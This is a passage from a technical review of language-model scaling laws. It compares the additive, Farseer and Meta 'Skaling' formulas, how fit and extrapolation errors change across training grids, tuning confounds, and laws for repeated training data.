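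The spread of Meta's results supports the same conclusion. The 2.43% is an average over five fits to different subsets of the runs, with a standard deviation of 1.93 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for the additive law. Some of the Farseer fits must have extrapolated much better than others, and StepFun's 0.50% is only one standard deviation below Meta's average.

The law is hard to fit because some of its constants sit inside one exponential and others inside two, so a small change in one can require large changes in the rest. StepFun tried fitting all nine constants at once, from more than 30,000 starting points, and got errors about ten times as large as with its staged method. For the additive law, fitting everything at once worked slightly better than the staged method. Bryant and Liu succeeded with a direct fit, but they used 200 random starts for this law and 30 for the others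 because it was more prone to local minima. The number of starts can't fully explain the difference in results, since Meta used 2,000.

The Meta team also tried StepFun's staged method and reported no significant improvement, which understates one of its results. On runs with more data than the fitted ones, the direct fit of the Farseer law had an error of 4.13%, while the staged fit matched the best law in Meta's comparison, which had an error of 0.88%. On the other tests, the staged fit's errors were within one standard deviation of the direct fit's, but for the seven large runs that range extends from 0.5% to 4.4%. The test also suited the staged method poorly, because the method relies on differences between neighbouring token budgets and cross-validation leaves gaps by removing runs at random.

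The two groups may not have fitted the same losses, either. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Meta's coefficients for the additive law give a loss of about 1.0. StepFun's formula gives 0.53 and Bryant and Liu's gives 0.54, and rounding can't explain a gap that large. StepFun's public file may contain more than one measure of loss. If Meta's measure is a constant multiple of the other, percentage errors are unaffected. If it comes from a different validation text, the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

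Even a clear win on the seven large runs would not prove that the interaction was responsible. Videau and colleagues also fitted the additive law to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which removes the irreducible loss E from the fit, and estimated E afterwards. The law's error on the seven runs fell from 2.46% to 0.79% with no change to the formula, so much of the original error came from a poor estimate of E. But the error on runs with more data rose from 1.98% to 2.61%, so an adjustment that improves an additive law in one region outside the grid may make it worse in another. The differencing test is better evidence of an interaction because it does not depend on E or on any extrapolation.

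Whether a developer should fit the additive law's five constants or the Farseer law's nine depends on the runs available. StepFun's staged method needs several evenly spaced token budgets for each model size, which few groups can afford. Bryant and Liu found that the Farseer law helped less on smaller collections of language-model runs. On the recovered Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, the Farseer law had an error of 1.5%, compared with 2.3% for the additive law, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. On a set of only 35 runs, both laws had an error of 3.7%.

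### The same law on computer code

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, applied both laws to models trained only on code. The study shares two authors with the Farseer paper and follows the same design on a smaller scale, with 117 runs covering models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens. The team measured loss on a private codebase to reduce the risk that the training data included the test material.

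On the 117 runs, the average error was 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for the additive law, a small gain for four more constants. As in the fit to ordinary text, the data exponent falls with model size, from about 0.35 at 0.2 billion parameters to 0.18 at 3.8 billion.

The gap was wider on three larger runs, which used similar amounts of compute in different ways:

| Parameters | Tokens | Error of the additive law | Error of the Farseer law |
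| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 3.46% | 0.95% |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 3.37% | 0.12% |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 1.70% | 1.04% |

The additive law overestimated the loss each time. As on ordinary text, a small difference inside the fitted range grew outside it, but three runs are too few to say how much it usually grows.

The Farseer fit has an irreducible loss of zero, compared with about 0.22 for the additive law. Luo and colleagues suggest that scaling may therefore have no ceiling, but the zero follows from the formula. Its first term falls to zero whenever a₃ is negative, however the real loss behaves beyond the fitted data. The true minimum must be above zero, because programmers make choices that no model could predict with certainty from the preceding text.

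When Videau and colleagues refitted the code runs, the additive law had an error of 0.28% on held-out runs inside the fitted range, compared with 0.89% for the Farseer law. On runs with more data, the errors were 0.60% and 3.74%. The Farseer fit again looks faulty, because its error on the runs with more data fell to 0.91% when the team fitted it to only a subset of low-compute runs. A sound fit should not improve so much when most of the runs are removed. Meta's search also excluded the b₂ value that Luo and colleagues published, −14.04, by requiring b₂ to be at least −10.

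But the additive law's 0.28% error is also much lower than the 1.03% that Luo and colleagues reported for the same formula on the same runs. Either their additive fit was poor or Meta again used a different measure of loss. The difference of 0.75 percentage points is more than three times the gap between the two laws in the original study.

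## Meta's one-exponent correction and an independent test

The Farseer law uses nine constants and a delicate fitting procedure to describe how model size and data interact. In August 2026, Videau and colleagues at Meta proposed raising the additive law's two-term sum to a power, which adds only one constant. In the same month, OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that develops open language models, tested the formula on its own runs. It had tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of N and D, so its runs also help show whether uneven tuning could be causing the interaction.

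### Measuring the interaction without a formula

The Meta team began by estimating the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, from the Farseer runs without assuming any scaling law. It used moving least squares, a method that fits a small curved patch to the losses around one point, reads off the slopes there and then moves to the next point. Let x and y be log N and log D measured from the chosen point, and let z be the logarithm of the loss. The patch is

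z ≈ c₀ + c₁x + c₂y + c₃x² + c₄xy + c₅y²

The fit uses only the nearest runs and gives the closest ones the most weight. A small penalty on large coefficients keeps it stable where the runs are badly placed. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are the slopes at the point, and c₄ is the mixed derivative of z.

Additivity is a claim about the loss, though, and c₄ describes its logarithm. Converting back gives

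∂²L/∂N∂D = (L/ND) · (c₄ + c₁c₂)

Both slopes are negative, so c₁c₂ is positive. Under an additive law, c₄ would equal −c₁c₂ and the bracket would be zero. A negative c₄ is therefore evidence of an interaction only if it is less than −c₁c₂.

The estimates of the mixed derivative were non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative. Non-zero estimates are weak evidence by themselves, because noise would also produce them, and second derivatives amplify noise. The consistency of the sign is better evidence, since noise should not favor either sign. The size of the mixed derivative also fell smoothly, roughly as N^−1.1 and D^−1.1.

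The negative sign means that more data increases the benefit of adding parameters, but the effect is modest. At a given model size, the slope with respect to N grew roughly as D^0.13, so with ten times the data, a small increase in model size reduces the loss by about 35% more. The slope with respect to D grew as N^0.07, or about 17% for ten times the parameters. Each slope depended far more strongly on its own variable, falling roughly as that variable raised to the power −1.3. Videau and colleagues note that the loss surface looks nearly additive judged by these slopes alone, which helps explain why the additive law does well in the middle of a grid.

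Its errors follow the saddle-shaped pattern described earlier. The predictions are too high where N and D are both small or both large, and too low where one is large and the other small. The errors are close to zero in the interior and grow towards the corners, reaching several percent where N and D are most unbalanced.

### One exponent around the sum

Meta's law, which the team calls Skaling, is

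L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 it is the additive law. (Kaplan's 2020 formula also has an outer exponent, but ties it to the other exponents.) Write u for the sum in the brackets. The slope with respect to model size is

∂L/∂N = −k · αA/N^(α+1) · u^(k−1)

and differentiating again with respect to D gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k − 1) · u^(k−2) · αA/N^(α+1) · βB/D^(β+1)

As in Kaplan's law, the mixed derivative is negative whenever the outer exponent k lies between 0 and 1. In the first formula, more data makes u smaller. Because k − 1 is negative, this makes u^(k−1) larger and the slope steeper.

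Suppose that k = 0.41 and that the size and data terms inside the brackets are both 1. Halving the size term lowers the loss by 2^0.41 − 1.5^0.41, or 0.148. If much more data has already cut the data term to 0.1, halving the size term lowers the loss by 1.1^0.41 − 0.6^0.41, or 0.229. The sum inside the brackets falls by 0.5 in both cases, but the loss falls about 55% more in the second.

Another way to read the law is to move the exponent to the other side:

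(L − E)^(1/k) = A/N^α + B/D^β

With k = 0.41, the reducible loss raised to a power of about 2.4 is the sum of separate terms for model size and data. The terms have the same form as Chinchilla's, but because they add up to a power of the loss, their exponents can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's. With unlimited data, the penalty for a finite model is A^k/N^(kα), so α must be multiplied by k before it is compared with the additive exponent.

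The single exponent also reproduces, in weaker form, StepFun's finding that the data exponent falls as models grow, which StepFun described with functions of N. In a small model the size term dominates u, and the remaining benefit of data shrinks roughly as 1/D^β, whereas in a very large model it shrinks as 1/D^(kβ). Meta's fit to the Farseer grid has β = 0.39 and k = 0.41, so the effective data exponent falls from 0.39 towards 0.16 as models grow. The change within the grid is much smaller. Between 5 billion and 50 billion tokens, the fitted coefficients give an exponent of about 0.32 for a model with 201 million parameters and 0.28 for one with 6.4 billion, compared with StepFun's 0.42 and 0.21.

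The slopes that the team measured without a formula provide a check on the fit. Under Meta's law, the slope with respect to N should grow with D at a rate of (1 − k)β times the data term's share of u. The slope with respect to D should grow with N at a rate of (1 − k)α times the size term's share. With α = 0.32, the measured rates of 0.13 and 0.07 imply average shares of about 56% for the data term and 37% for the size term. These add up to about 93% rather than the expected 100%, so the agreement is good but not perfect.

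Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues had already used this formula in the Apple study *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They used it to predict the losses of ordinary models, as one part of a law for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. From 73 runs they fitted an outer exponent of 0.452, with a 90% interval of 0.442 to 0.461. They mention in a footnote that leaving the exponents free gave a significantly better fit and extrapolation, but they do not report a comparison with the additive law.

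That interval is probably too narrow. The interval for A runs from 3,346 to 3,360, less than half a percent wide, while Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data had a standard error of 26% on the same coefficient, even with three times as many runs. The Chinchilla paper also reported very narrow intervals, because its optimiser stopped early. The value of k is close to Meta's, though the text, models and method of setting the learning rate were different.

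### The trouble with a product term

A more obvious way to add an interaction is to leave the additive law alone and append a third term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/(N^μ · D^ν)

The mixed derivative is now μνG/(N^(μ+1) · D^(ν+1)), which has the same sign as G. Matching the measurements requires a negative G. The new term then works as a discount on the loss, largest for small models with little data, and the discount shrinks as the model grows. Adding parameters improves the main size term and at the same time takes away some of the discount:

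∂L/∂N = −αA/N^(α+1) + μ|G|/(N^(μ+1) · D^ν)

Which part wins depends on the exponents. Since the measured mixed derivative falls as N^−1.1, μ should be about 0.1, while α is 0.27 in Meta's additive fit to the same runs. The harmful part therefore fades more slowly than the helpful one, gaining on it by a factor of about 1.5 with every tenfold increase in N. It overtakes when N passes

[αA · D^ν / (μ|G|)]^(1/(α−μ))

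Beyond this size, the formula predicts that a larger model trained on the same data will have higher loss. The threshold is lowest for small datasets. A positive G would avoid this failure but give the interaction the wrong sign.

Videau and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that no single product term can both match the observed interaction and keep the loss falling. If μ = α and ν = β, the slope becomes −α(A − |G|/D^β)/N^(α+1), which is negative for every model size once D^β exceeds |G|/A. With Meta's additive exponents, the mixed derivative would then fall as N^−1.27 instead of N^−1.1, so their objection depends on an exponent estimated from noisy second derivatives. The outer exponent is still the better choice, because the predicted loss falls with N and D everywhere for any positive k, and it adds only one constant instead of the product term's three. In the OpenEuroLLM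 study, Ajroldi and colleagues considered the product term but dropped it because it would have needed a negative G.

### Accuracy on two grids

The Meta team compared the laws by fitting each one, with the same optimiser, to 302 of the Farseer runs and to SK-Grid, its own grid of 134 runs. SK-Grid covers models from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and budgets from 316 million to 316 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. The team capped the compute of each run, so the smallest models were trained at all 16 token budgets and the largest at only one.

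From each grid the team held out the runs with the largest models, the runs with the most data for each remaining model, and a few additional runs beyond the grid in both respects. For SK-Grid there are three of these far runs, with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters and about ten times the compute of the most expensive run in the grid. The table gives mean absolute percentage errors:

| Test | Additive law | Meta's law |
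| --- | --- | --- |
| Farseer, inside the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% |
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more data | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| Farseer, far runs | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| SK-Grid, inside the fitted range | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| SK-Grid, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| SK-Grid, more data | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| SK-Grid, far runs | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The improvement on SK-Grid's far runs is large in absolute terms. Meta's additive coefficients predict a loss of around 2.2 nats for such runs, so the error falls from about 0.11 nats (5.17%) to about 0.015 nats (0.70%). Three runs are a small sample, but the other SK-Grid tests also show an improvement.

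Farseer's seven far runs are harder to interpret. Meta's law more than halves the additive law's error on runs that are larger in only model size or only data, but it barely improves on the additive law when runs are larger in both. Fitting Meta's law to a subset of the grid with a tenth of the compute predicted the far runs better (1.51% error) than fitting it to the full grid. That shouldn't happen if the formula is right and the far runs belong to the same family as the others.

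The result also depends on the fitting method. With the team's method of fitting differences between pairs of runs, the additive law had the lower error on Farseer's seven far runs, at 0.79% against 1.55% for Meta's law. On SK-Grid's far runs, the same method gave errors of 3.67% for the additive law and 0.41% for Meta's. The evidence for the outer exponent therefore has to come from SK-Grid and the larger held-out sets rather than from Farseer's far runs.

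One of those larger sets consists of the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute. Meta's law had an average error of 0.60% on them, compared with 2.34% for the additive law and 0.80% for the Farseer law. Fitting a separate power law in compute for each ratio of tokens to parameters, as DeepSeek and others do when they scale at a fixed ratio, gave an error of 0.99%.

The additive law did worst on this test at ordinary ratios, with an error of 3.47% for runs with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.52% below that range and 1.94% above it. This is consistent with the saddle, even though its errors are smallest in the middle of the grid, because scaling up at a balanced ratio leads towards the corner where N and D are both large, and errors rise there too. The missing interaction can therefore affect a developer who always trains at 20 tokens per parameter.

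### An L-shaped set of cheap runs

Most of the compute in a grid goes into the corner with the largest models and the longest runs. Videau and colleagues propose training only the two edges that use the least compute, which together form an L. One edge consists of the smallest models trained on many amounts of data, which traces the data term. The other consists of models of many sizes trained on the smallest amounts of data, which traces the size term.

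This reduced the compute for fitting from 5.0 × 10²² to 5.1 × 10²¹ operations on Farseer, a factor of ten, and from 3.1 × 10²¹ to 6.5 × 10²⁰ on SK-Grid, a factor of about five. (The study's abstract mentions only the factor of ten.) Meta's law survived the cut and the additive law did not:

| Test | Additive law, full grid | Additive law, L | Meta's law, L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farseer, inside the grid | 0.77% | 2.51% | 0.85% |
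| Farseer, far runs | 2.46% | 9.82% | 1.51% |
| SK-Grid, inside the grid | 0.81% | 2.19% | 0.33% |
| SK-Grid, far runs | 5.17% | 14.63% | 1.15% |

The additive law fails because it applies the effects fitted on the grid's edges unchanged to the rest of the grid. On one edge, the models are small and gain relatively little from more data. The law predicts the same small gain for the largest models, so its error grows with distance from the edge.

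The difference-of-differences test needs four corners, and an L has only three. It has no large model trained on a lot of data, so it cannot show how much such a model gains from the combination. The fit has to infer k from how the loss bends along each edge and from small differences between neighbouring models within an edge. This works if the formula is right, but the L won't reveal an interaction that takes a different form, so a developer needs at least a few runs towards the missing corner as a check. The study also compares the L only with the full grid, so we don't know whether another design using the same compute, such as a thin scatter of runs across the grid, would do as well.

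### Weaker coupling on code and on the Chinchilla runs

On the two main grids, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. It was much closer to 1 in two other collections of runs. For StepFun's runs on computer code, k was 0.77 on the full grid and 0.90 on an L-shaped subset. For the 245 recovered Chinchilla runs, it was 0.77.

The gains were mixed. On the Chinchilla runs, Meta's law had an error of 0.61% inside the fitted range, against 0.63% for the additive law, and 1.28% against 1.16% on the largest models. Both differences are within the spread between repeated fits. On the runs with the most data, its error was 0.51% against 0.63%, a difference slightly larger than that spread. On code, its error was 0.24% against 0.28% inside the fitted range and 0.26% against 0.60% on runs with more data, so even a weak coupling can matter outside the fitted range.

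The additive law can extrapolate poorly on the Chinchilla runs even though the outer exponent brings little improvement. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law describes these runs well when fitted to all those at fixed compute budgets. When it was fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. An interaction between model size and data could cause this, as could poorly determined coefficients.

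The exact value of k is uncertain. The Meta team gives a standard deviation of 0.06 for the Chinchilla runs, but this understates the uncertainty because it comes from five fits that share most of their data. Scaling-law fits of this kind are also loosely determined in general. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) showed this in *Ambiguous Fits* using the additive law on four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs. They fitted the law in the standard way, then searched for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well. When they extrapolated these fits at 20 tokens per parameter, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between fits by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

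Some of that disagreement came from imperfect optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the best attainable. But better optimisation does not always remove it. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the optimum whose implied compute differed by a factor of about 75.

Every additive fit is also a fit of Meta's law with k = 1, so adding k cannot reduce this ambiguity at a given level of fitting error. A low k alone is therefore weaker evidence of an interaction than better predictions on runs left out of the fit.

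### The OpenEuroLLM test

The OpenEuroLLM runs provide such predictions from a team that had no part in designing the formula. Ajroldi and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of filtered web text. Each long run kept its learning rate constant after a warmup. At chosen points between 6 billion and 200 billion tokens, the team branched off a copy and lowered its learning rate over the last 20% of the budget, which gave a finished model for each budget. The team estimates that this took about half as much compute as separate runs with cosine schedules.

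For each combination of N and D, the team tried at least 15 pairs of learning rate and batch size and kept the lowest loss. It then fitted both laws to the five smaller models and used them to predict the loss of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The additive law fitted the middle of the grid well but the extremes poorly. As D increased, the gap between measured and predicted loss rose for small models and fell for large ones, the same saddle pattern as before. On the held-out model, the root-mean-square error was 0.0174 for the additive law and 0.0056 for Meta's. Five runs of a small model that differed only in random seed had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.0027 nats, so the error of Meta's law is only about twice the seed noise.

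The fitted exponent was k = 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03, which puts it about 18 standard errors below the additive value of 1. That standard error is too small, because the resampling treats branches of the same long run as independent even though they share most of their training. But it would have to be many times larger for the fit to be consistent with k = 1.

With the published coefficients, the law is

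L = 1.03 + (23,430/N^0.491 + 4,630/D^0.3496)^0.4105

and it predicts these losses:

| | 0.1 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters | Saving from the larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion tokens | 2.840 | 2.455 | 0.385 |
| 100 billion tokens | 2.688 | 2.228 | 0.460 |
| Saving from more data | 0.152 | 0.227 | |

(The coefficients are averages over refits to resampled runs, so the losses are approximate. The additive coefficients, averaged in the same way, are no use for a comparison. They give more than 4 nats for the smallest run here, because a few refits with a huge B dominate its average.)

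Under an additive law, the two loss reductions in the right-hand column would be equal. Instead, the larger model lowers the loss by 0.075 nats more at 100 billion tokens than at 10 billion, an increase of about a fifth. Ten times the data also lowers the larger model's loss by 1.5 times as much as the smaller model's. Independent errors of 0.0027 nats in each of the four measured losses would shift the 0.075-nat difference by only about 0.005.

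The held-out model is less than twice the size of the largest one in the fit, so this is a short extrapolation. Ajroldi and colleagues say it is unclear whether laws fitted at this scale hold at much larger ones. The test is good evidence that the interaction exists between 47 million and 1.7 billion parameters, but it provides little evidence about models a hundred times as large.

### Could poor tuning produce the interaction?

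Unsuitable settings make the measured loss higher than the model could have reached. If the excess depended only on N, or only on D, it would cancel in the difference of differences, so only an excess that depends on the combination of N and D can create a false interaction.

This could happen because the best learning rate depends on both model size and data. In the runs of Ajroldi and colleagues, it falls with model size, as N^−0.42, and, when tuned together with the batch size, rises slightly with data, as D^0.09. Suppose someone used a single learning rate for every run, and it was too high for the large models. More data would raise the best rate towards the one in use, so that rate would suit the large models better in long runs than in short ones. Large models would then appear to gain extra from data, as they do under Meta's law with k below 1.

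Using a single batch size for every run would have the opposite effect, hiding some of the real interaction between N and D. The best batch size rises with both, so a large model trained for a long time would be furthest from its best setting, and its loss would be too high.

A rough estimate suggests that the false effect from the learning rate is small. In the distillation runs of Busbridge and colleagues, a tenfold change in learning rate moved the loss by less than 0.1 nats. Assume that the cost of a wrong learning rate grows with the square of its distance from the best value on a logarithmic scale, and that it reaches 0.1 nats when the rate is ten times too high or too low. For ten times the parameters and ten times the data, a fixed learning rate would then create a false difference of

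2 × 0.1 × 0.417 × 0.0862 ≈ 0.007 nats

That is about a tenth of the 0.075 nats in the OpenEuroLLM fit. (It ignores the way in which learning rate and batch size affect each other.) None of the main grids used a fixed learning rate anyway:

| Runs | How the team set the learning rate and batch size | k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farseer | Formulas in N and D | 0.41 to 0.45 |
| SK-Grid | Similar formulas, refitted to Meta's models | 0.31 |
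| Apple's 73 runs | A scheme that carries the best learning rate from small models to large | 0.45 |
| OpenEuroLLM | Best of at least 15 pairs for each N and D | 0.41 |

Videau and colleagues concede that a different recipe can change the apparent interaction and that a badly tuned grid might weaken it. They think this partly explains why k is closer to 1 on the Chinchilla runs. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because StepFun's runs on code show much weaker coupling than its runs on ordinary text, despite a similar design.

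Meta's own recipe may also be flawed. As printed, the rule for SK-Grid sets the batch size from the model's size alone, while Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rule gives a batch of roughly 0.2 million tokens at every budget, while the OpenEuroLLM formula gives about 1.6 million at 100 billion tokens. If the rule isn't a misprint, the longest SK-Grid runs may have used batches far too small, which could partly explain the low value of 0.31. SK-Grid does avoid another possible flaw of the Farseer runs, which used a fixed warmup of 2,000 steps. Its warmup is 10% of each run's length.

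The OpenEuroLLM runs are the best evidence against the objection, because the team searched for good settings at each N and D and the interaction was still there. The learning rates they tried were a factor of two apart, so the best value lies within a factor of about 1.4 of one of them. On the assumption used above, an error of that size raises the loss by around 0.002 nats. Picking the lowest of 15 or more noisy losses also makes each reported loss slightly too low, by an amount similar to the noise between seeds. Both effects are far smaller than 0.075 nats, and they would have to vary with N and D in a particular pattern to look like an interaction.

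The search did not vary the warmup, which stayed at 2,000 steps. Xu and colleagues tuned the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) as well as the learning rate and the number of passes, and still found that larger models benefited more from additional data. Their runs, however, repeated a small dataset. Poor tuning may therefore shift k from one grid to another, but it is unlikely to cause the interaction.

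## Repeated data and models too large for their data

The interactions measured so far come from training runs that used each text once. Compute budgets have grown faster than the supply of good text, so many developers must make several passes (epochs) over the same data. If U is the number of unique tokens and D is still the number of tokens processed, one pass gives D = U and 16 passes give D = 16U. The additive law has only one data variable, so anyone who applies it to repeated text has to choose whether that variable counts unique tokens or processed tokens.

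The additive law fails on repeated data whether D means unique tokens or tokens processed. If D means unique tokens, the law implies that repetition doesn't reduce loss. But Xu and colleagues trained a model with 257 million parameters that reached a loss of 5.03 after one pass over 100 million tokens, and 3.42 after 16 passes with well-tuned settings. If D means tokens processed, the law implies that repeated tokens reduce loss as much as new ones. But Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimate that eight passes over 200 million tokens leave a model with 250 million parameters 0.135 nats worse than 1.6 billion fresh tokens would.

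### Effective data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed the first widely used repair. They kept the additive law but replaced D with an effective amount of data, in which each repeat counts for less than the one before:

D_eff = U · [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. When R is small, D_eff is close to the number of tokens processed. As R grows, D_eff levels off at U·(1 + R*).

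Their public collection holds 324 runs on C4, with models of 7 million to 8.7 billion parameters, most of them trained on repeated text. The best-known finding is that up to about four passes over the same text are almost as good as training on as much fresh text. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the formula to these runs and got R* = 23.8, which is consistent with that finding. It makes four passes worth 3.8 passes of fresh text, and 40 passes worth only 20. When they fitted the formula to their own runs, R* was 7.8 and four passes were worth 3.5.

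Muennighoff's team also applied the same saturating formula to model size. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U unique tokens add less and less to a model's effective size, so the effective size of a large model depends on the amount of unique text in its training data. N and U therefore interact, but only for models above that threshold.

Neither effective quantity ever falls, so the predicted loss can't rise with more passes or more parameters. But real losses rise when a model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of the training text that don't carry over to new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out that Muennighoff's team knew of this and removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting.

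The size correction may also have been compensating for poorly fitted coefficients. Muennighoff's team took the five additive coefficients from a fit to DeepMind's C4 runs, not from their own. Lovelace and colleagues found that these coefficients explained only 71% of the variation in loss among Muennighoff's 29 single-pass runs, which repeat no data. Refitting the coefficients to those runs raised the figure to 99%. The constant that limits effective model size then rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which in practice removes the size correction. The refitted law also favours larger models and fewer passes, the opposite of the published recommendation.

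### A cap and an overfitting term

Bryant and Liu give unique data and training length separate terms, and add a ceiling on the loss. With D for tokens processed and U for unique tokens (the paper writes T and D), their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

The first term of h penalizes small models and the second penalizes short training, whether or not the text repeats. The third, the overfitting term, grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique data increases. L is the lowest validation loss at any point in the run, so the overfitting term has to describe added loss that stopping early does not prevent.

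L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of V tokens it is ln V, or 10.37 nats when V is 32,000, so it needs no fitting. As h grows, h/(1 + h) approaches 1 and the loss approaches L₀, much as in Rosenfeld's law of 2019. The additive law has no ceiling, so with the 2022 coefficients it predicts that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than about 900,000 tokens will have a loss above L₀. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, so with one pass over the data and no overfitting term, the formula reduces to the additive law.

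The cap couples N and D by itself, even if c is zero. The slope with respect to model size is

∂L/∂N = (L₀ − E)/(1 + h)² · ∂h/∂N

More data lowers h, which makes the factor in front larger. If h falls from 0.15 to 0.10, the slope becomes about 9% steeper. So the cap makes extra parameters more valuable when there is more data. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction in the same direction on the Farseer runs.

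The overfitting term couples N and U directly, because neither can be separated from the other in N^γ/U^δ. Its mixed derivative is

−cγδ · N^(γ−1)/U^(δ+1)

which is negative, so the harm from extra parameters shrinks as unique data grows. The term also has a consequence that no other law discussed so far shares. With unlimited training, the b term vanishes, and what is left of h falls with N and then rises. The best model size is

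N* = [αa·U^δ/(γc)]^(1/(α+γ))

Beyond N*, a larger model does worse on the same data, whatever the compute budget. With the constants fitted to Muennighoff's runs, N* is about 0.6 billion parameters for 0.8 billion unique tokens and about 3 billion parameters for 8 billion unique tokens. These figures are rough because the interval for γ runs from 0.6 to 1.7.

### Eighteen extrapolation tests

Bryant and Liu trained four families of models that make many passes over small datasets:

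- simple networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), with up to 74 million parameters and 10 to 60,000 images
- residual networks that classify photographs (CIFAR-100), with 500 to 50,000 images
- networks that predict the pressure of a fluid in a porous material (Darcy flow), with 10 to 9,000 simulated examples
- transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with up to 29 million parameters and 10,000 to 500 million unique tokens.

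They also refitted the law to five published collections of language-model runs. On each of the nine sets they held out about a tenth of the runs, choosing first those with the most compute and then those with the most unique data. The table gives the errors for the high-compute tests, as root-mean-square errors in the logarithm of the loss, and the fitted exponent γ, which controls how fast overfitting grows with model size:

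| Runs | Additive law | Effective-data law | Bryant and Liu's law | γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.127 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.156 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.11 |
| Darcy flow | 0.322 | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.00 |
| TinyStories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.183 | 0.03 |
| Chinchilla | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Muennighoff | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.79 |
| Gadre (overtrained models) | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.014 | term is zero |
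| Porian | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.063 | term is zero |
| Farseer | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.20 |

Across both kinds of test, the new law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 cases. The additive law was slightly better on MNIST with the most unique data (0.124 against 0.137), and the effective-data law had less than half the new law's error on the high-compute TinyStories runs. The TinyStories result is more awkward for the new law because it comes from the only one of the four new experiments on language.

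The count of 16 is slightly inflated. Every law had exactly the same error in both tests on the Gadre runs, so both tests must have held out the same four runs. But the law also did clearly better on most of the other sets.

It is less clear that overfitting explains the improvement. In the four new experiments, accuracy fell most when Bryant and Liu removed the overfitting term. But U appears only in that term, so removing it also removes the law's dependence on the amount of unique data. The result shows that U matters, but it doesn't show that N and U interact. The exponent γ is more direct evidence of whether they do, and it is about 0.1 or less in all four experiments. On Darcy flow it is zero, so the term depends on data alone. On TinyStories, ten times the parameters increases the term by only about 8%. For a million unique tokens, the fitted constants give an N* near 200 million parameters,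 about seven times the largest model in the experiment.

On single-pass runs, much of the benefit may come from the cap. Without the overfitting term, the law has as many fitted constants as the additive law, but it still fitted three of the four single-pass collections better. It reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.047 on Porian's runs, from 0.024 to 0.018 on Gadre's and from 0.009 to 0.007 on Farseer's. It was slightly worse on the Chinchilla runs. When the full law is fitted to those runs, the "overfitting" term barely depends on N and acts as a second power law in data, so its name is misleading there.

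### A penalty that grows with each pass

Lovelace and colleagues leave the additive law intact for the first pass and add a penalty for repetition:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

The total number of training tokens is D = U·(1 + R), where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Repeated tokens therefore reduce the data term as much as new ones would, and a separate penalty term accounts for the harm from repetition. The penalty is zero on a single pass, where R = 0. Its simplest form is P·R·N/U, where N is the model size and P is the only new constant.

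The team trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text. The runs with repeated data went up to 500 million parameters and 16 passes. The team fitted the five additive coefficients to the single-pass runs, then held them fixed while fitting the penalty. Among the repeated runs, the effective-data law explained 58% of the variation in loss, the one-constant penalty 95%, and the full version 99%. The penalty also did better on Muennighoff's runs, which the team had not used to design it.

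The fitted exponents are δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64, so the damage grows faster than in proportion to the number of repeats. For 200 million unique tokens, the fit gives:

| Passes | Data term | Penalty, 250 million parameters | Penalty, 500 million parameters | Loss, 250 million | Loss, 500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 0 | 3.901 | 3.777 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.083 | 3.305 | 3.232 |
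| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.343 | 3.208 | 3.292 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 1.229 | 3.408 | 4.030 |

The larger model's loss is lower by 0.123 nats after one pass and by 0.073 after four, but higher after eight. This interaction has the opposite sign in single-pass grids, where more tokens increase the larger model's advantage. No formula with a single D can describe both, because it would count new and repeated tokens in the same way.

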